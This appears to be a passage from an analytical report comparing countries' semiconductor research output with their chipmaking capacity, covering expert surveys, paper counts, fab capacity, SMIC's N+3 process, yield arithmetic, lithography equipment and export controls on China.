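The Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP), a South Korean think tank, asked 39 experts to compare countries' semiconductor technology on a scale where 100% is the highest benchmark. Asia Times reported the results in 2025. KISTEP concluded that China had overtaken South Korea in nearly every major area. In a category of advanced memory that includes resistance-based memory, a possible successor to flash, China scored 94.1% and South Korea 90.9%. In high-performance, low-power AI chips, China scored 88.3% and South Korea 84.1%.

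Experts can consider unpublished work and practical skill, which paper counts miss. But 39 people are too few to measure small differences precisely. Suppose their estimates of the gap between the two countries have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error would then be 10 ÷ √39 = 1.6 points, and the 95% margin of error about ±3.1 points. The 3.2-point gap in memory would barely exceed that margin, and the 4.2-point gap in AI chips would exceed it by about 1 point.

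A larger panel would reduce random error but not a bias the experts share. They may have read the same news about China's progress, for example, or hope that a warning will bring more funding for South Korean research. Few people are likely to know memory, AI chips and the state of Chinese laboratories equally well.

China also leads South Korea at ISSCC, by 124 papers to 45, a much wider gap than the few percent between their KISTEP scores. Paper counts grow with the size of a country, while KISTEP's scores compare the level of its technology. South Korea has far more ISSCC papers per person, since China has about 27 times its population but fewer than three times its papers.

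### Where the measures agree and clash

| Share of world total | China | United States | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almanac chip papers, 2019–2024 | 22% | 13% | 5% | 3% |
| Almanac top-cited papers, 2019–2024 | 18% | 18% | 6% | 5% |
| International semiconductor applications, 2025 (estimate) | 30% | 18% | 32% | 8% |
| ISSCC papers, 2027 | 44% | 18% | 4% | 16% |

China is first or close to first on every measure in the table and in ASPI's tracker, so its high position is unlikely to be just a product of ETO's classifier or of home citations. The size of its lead over the United States is much less certain, ranging from no lead among top-cited papers to a 2.5-to-one lead at ISSCC.

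The American share hardly varies, but Japan's ranges from 4% to 32%. Japanese companies are major suppliers of chipmaking materials and machines, which could explain why Japan has many patents and few circuit papers. South Korea does much better at ISSCC than in the Almanac, perhaps because its chip research is concentrated in a few strong companies and universities.

The clearest mismatch between the Almanac and ISSCC is India's position. India nearly ties with the United States in the Almanac's current figures, but Taiwan ranks fifth at ISSCC 2027 with ten papers, so India has at most ten, or less than 4% of the total. Indian researchers may work mainly on topics outside ISSCC's scope, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on India's high position in the Almanac.

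## Why research output and manufacturing capability diverge

Taiwan is home to TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that sells machines for EUV lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Neither country is in the top ten for chip papers in the 2019–2024 figures, where Italy is tenth with 2,023. India is third, although it has very little chip manufacturing.

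The company counts don't match manufacturing strength either. ETO's current list of the ten leading companies runs from Samsung, with 275 papers, to Infineon, a German chipmaker, with 61. State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, has 98, more than ASML, which is ninth with 66. TSMC isn't on the list, so it has no more than 61 papers, about a tenth of the 611 it had in the 2018–2023 figures. Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, are also missing.

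The papers that chip companies publish are cited often. Of Samsung's 275 papers, 100 (36%) are top-cited, as are 65 of Intel's 154 (42%), compared with 10% of papers worldwide. The research seems to be good, so the low totals probably mean that these companies publish little of it.

### Where the factories are

The manufacturing figures below come from the OECD's *The chip landscape* and mostly describe 2025. They give the monthly capacity of fabs, or chip factories, in millions of 8-inch silicon wafers. A fab that can make several types of chip appears in several rows.

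| Type of chip | Largest capacity | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic (under 20 nm) | Taiwan, 1.55 | United States, 0.84 | China, 0.39 |
| Mature logic (20 nm and above) | China, 4.23 | Taiwan, 2.48 | Japan, 1.24 |
| Commodity memory | South Korea, 4.58 | China, 2.37 | Japan, 2.21 |
| Analog | China, 3.64 | Taiwan, 2.09 | United States, 1.90 |
| Power | China, 6.28 | Taiwan, 2.42 | Japan, 1.60 |

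China publishes many papers and also leads in manufacturing three of the five chip types. Research output and manufacturing capacity diverge in advanced logic, which includes the processors in new phones and the chips that run AI. Taiwan has four times China's capacity for advanced logic but less than a tenth as many papers.

The "under 20 nm" category understates the gap because it includes process nodes that the leading companies introduced more than a decade ago. A 12-inch wafer, the standard size for advanced chips, has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so China's 0.39 million 8-inch wafers are equivalent to about 173,000 12-inch wafers. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or below by the end of the year, and 60,000 in 2026. If SMIC has nearly all of China's capacity at those nodes, the 2025 estimate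 is only about a quarter of the country's advanced logic capacity.

The OECD warns that it probably underestimates China's capacity, because information about it is limited and arrives late. Its figures also ignore yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, so a fab where most chips fail can be listed with the same capacity as one where nearly all work.

India appears in the data mainly as a future producer. In *The Chip Landscape*, Kotasthane (2025) puts its planned capacity at about 50,000 wafers a month. China's existing capacity for mature logic is roughly 85 times as large, or closer to 38 times if India's figure refers to 12-inch wafers, as is usual for a new plant.

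### China's most advanced chips

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is N+3. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made with N+3, and measured its transistors under an electron microscope. They found a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6 process, which is now several generations old.

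Ahmad and Wagner classify SMIC's N+3 as a third-generation 7 nm process. A second laboratory's teardown, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, found that its density is well below that of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, although some accounts call it 5 nm. Reports from 2022 and 2023 that put SMIC at 7 nm therefore describe an older process, but the class they give is still roughly right. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia is using for its newest AI chips, is about twice as dense as N+3.

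Comparing finished chips by density also understates the gap between them. Ahmad and Wagner compared the fastest core in Huawei's processor with one of Apple's low-power cores. Apple's core did 20% more work on 1 watt than Huawei's did on 4.5 watts, making it 5.4 times as efficient. The difference comes partly from Apple's design and partly from the better process used to make its chip.

Huawei has since found a way to fit in more transistors without a new process. Its Kirin 9050 Pro, launched in autumn 2026, stacks two dies, or pieces of silicon. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports the company's claim of a 55% increase in density at the same node. *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (IT之家, 2026) reports that an online analyst who studied photographs of the chip identified one die as N+3 and the other, which holds memory, as the older N+2. Stacking puts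 more transistors into each square millimetre of the package, but each layer of silicon is no denser than before. The 55% gain comes from design and packaging, and SMIC's ability to print small transistors hasn't changed.

### From a working device to a working factory

A paper on a new transistor can succeed if a few devices work in a laboratory, but a fab has to make billions work on each chip, across thousands of wafers a month. Much of the knowledge this takes is tacit, meaning that engineers learn it from experience and would struggle to write it down. For instance, they know how a particular machine behaves after cleaning, or which small change in one step will cause a fault twenty steps later.

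Chipmakers keep much of their manufacturing knowledge secret, so it spreads more through staff and contracts than through journals. SMIC is now licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, and Ahmad and Wagner report that it is doing so at the government's direction. The state would have less reason to intervene if Hua Hong's engineers could work out the processes from published research.

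Yield shows how much this knowledge is worth. A simple model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins a die:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Huawei's Ascend AI chips are realistic examples of die size. According to the research group Epoch AI, the Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². A 12-inch wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. The defect rates in the table are invented for illustration and are not estimates for SMIC.

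| Defects per cm² | Yield, 665 mm² die | Working dies per wafer | Yield, 400 mm² die | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 3 | 14% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 21 | 45% | 64 |
| 0.1 | 51% | 41 | 67% | 96 |

At 0.2 defects per cm², the yield of the larger die is e^(−0.2 × 6.65), or 26%, and the wafer produces 21 working dies. If engineers halve the defect rate, the same machines produce 41. Reducing the die to 400 mm² helps even more, because more dies fit on the wafer and each is less likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950, which depends much more on SMIC than the 910C did. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies.

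Yield improves with volume because engineers learn from the failures on each wafer. They test the chips, look for patterns in where failures occur, trace them to a machine or process step, and fix the cause. A fab that processes more wafers has more failures to study and finds rare faults sooner. Taiwan's large advanced capacity therefore gives its engineers more chances to learn, while a university that makes a handful of test wafers gets very few.

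SMIC's yields are hard to establish from outside. Taking a phone apart can't reveal them, because chips that failed never went into a phone. One indirect sign, mentioned by IT之家, is that Huawei uses the Kirin 9050 Pro only in its most expensive models, which may mean that few of the stacked chips work after packaging.

Many papers also concern devices that no factory makes yet, such as transistors made from two-dimensional materials. Even successful ideas can take more than a decade to reach production. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, presented early versions of the FinFET, a transistor with a raised fin, in the late 1990s, and Intel began selling chips with them in 2012. EUV lithography took over 30 years to go from the first printed patterns in the 1980s to mass production around 2019. At the FinFET's pace, devices from papers of 2019–2024 would reach factories in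 the 2030s, though most will never be manufactured. New circuit designs can reach products much faster because fabs can often make them with existing processes.

### Equipment and export controls

Manufacturing chips requires machines as well as knowledge, and for some steps only one or a few companies make those machines. A fab needs EUV machines for nodes below 6 nm, and US-led export controls stop ASML from selling them to China. Export controls also ended Huawei's access to TSMC in late 2020. Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers.

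SMIC lacks EUV machines, so it uses older ones with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose longer wavelength cannot print such fine patterns directly. To make the fins of its transistors, it appears to print lines 128 nm apart, coat the sides of each line with a thin film, and remove the original line. This leaves two lines of film for each printed line, which halves the spacing to 64 nm. A second round reduces it to 32 nm. Each round adds cost and machine time and can introduce defects and misalignment, so SMIC spends more than TSMC to reach the density of N6.

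China has started to make its own DUV machines. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes a move towards limited commercial use in July 2026. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts production at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

China is further from making its own EUV machines. It has a prototype, but James reports that the prototype has made no chips. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90% of it was Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, wrote a few days later that China was still far behind. ASML's commercial machines have sources of about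 250 watts or more. With the same optics and materials, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long as a 250-watt one to expose each wafer. Besides a brighter source, a production machine needs extremely precise mirrors and has to run for months with few interruptions.

Memory is currently the tightest constraint on AI chip production. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed right beside the logic. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Of the 2026 chips, about 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory and about 510,000 will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. There is enough Chinese-made HBM for only about 240,000. Nvidia will produce 5.9 million much more powerful chips, so Huawei's total computing power comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's.

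The yield table supports the view that logic dies are not the main limit. At two dies per chip, 1.5 million chips need 3 million dies. At 64 working dies per wafer, that is about 47,000 wafers, or roughly one month of the capacity that SemiAnalysis estimated for SMIC at the end of 2025. At 19 working dies per wafer, it would take about three and a half months. This calculation is rough because phone processors need the same capacity and some Ascend chips use the larger die, but it suggests that a better process at SMIC would not by itself bring Huawei's output close to Nvidia's. Huawei conceded in September 2026 that it couldn't meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

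### What the papers predict

Zachary Arnold of ETO and Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told *Nature* that China's research could raise its future capability and weaken export controls. Chen Yunji, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has pointed to how far China's manufacturing lags behind. These views are compatible because Chen is describing the present. It is harder to say whether the new research offers a way around the equipment that China cannot buy.

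Photonics research might give China a way around export controls. The channels that carry light across a chip are hundreds of nanometres wide, so a fab can print them with older machines, and China has more capacity for mature chips than any other country. Two-dimensional materials look less promising. A competitive processor would still need billions of transistors, printed as finely as today's silicon ones, and engineers would have to learn how to make them at high yield. China could lead in papers on these materials and still need the same lithography machines.

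Research on chip design could have a quicker effect. Stacked chips such as the Kirin 9050 Pro need new software to lay out circuits across several layers. Ahmad and Wagner report that researchers at Peking University, which ranks sixth among organizations in the Almanac by number of chip papers, recently announced a prototype of such software. If Huawei adopts it, university research will have helped make up for the missing EUV machines within a few years.

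Epoch AI's forecast is a good argument that export controls still limit China's chipmaking. Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before then. If Huawei relies only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its computing output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Forecasts that far ahead could easily be wrong, and a faster increase in Chinese memory production would change the numbers most. But Nvidia is improving too, so Huawei could meet its own targets without catching up.

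Ahmad and Wagner give more weight to what China has achieved under the controls. They think the restrictions raised the cost of advanced chips without stopping progress, and that sanctions on SMIC will matter less as its methods spread to other companies. They also say that China is not closing the gap with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, so they disagree with Epoch AI more about what counts as success than about the technology. Matching Nvidia is much harder than supplying chips for phones, which China may already do well enough. Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* gives Huawei's total since 2023.

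*SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites industry observers who consider the shift to domestic chips irreversible even if the United States relaxes its controls. SMIC's record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion, 91% of it from China, is evidence of strong domestic demand but weak evidence about advanced manufacturing, because the products SMIC credits for the growth include power-management and controller chips, which do not need an advanced node.

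The controls may also have increased Chinese research, so some of the papers may be a response to the manufacturing gap. It is unclear from the totals whether this happened. China's count rose between 2018 and 2023 as the United States tightened its restrictions, but India's also rose without such pressure. China's share of papers at the three leading chip conferences had also more than doubled between 2015 and 2020, before the broad American controls of October 2022.

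There is better evidence that controls changed what Chinese researchers work on. Ahmad and Wagner argue that losing access to Western design software forced Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities to develop their own. To test for a wider effect, researchers could compare Chinese papers on restricted technologies, such as lithography, with those on unrestricted areas of chip research before and after October 2022. If the controls spurred research, output should have grown faster than its earlier trend after that date only in the restricted areas.
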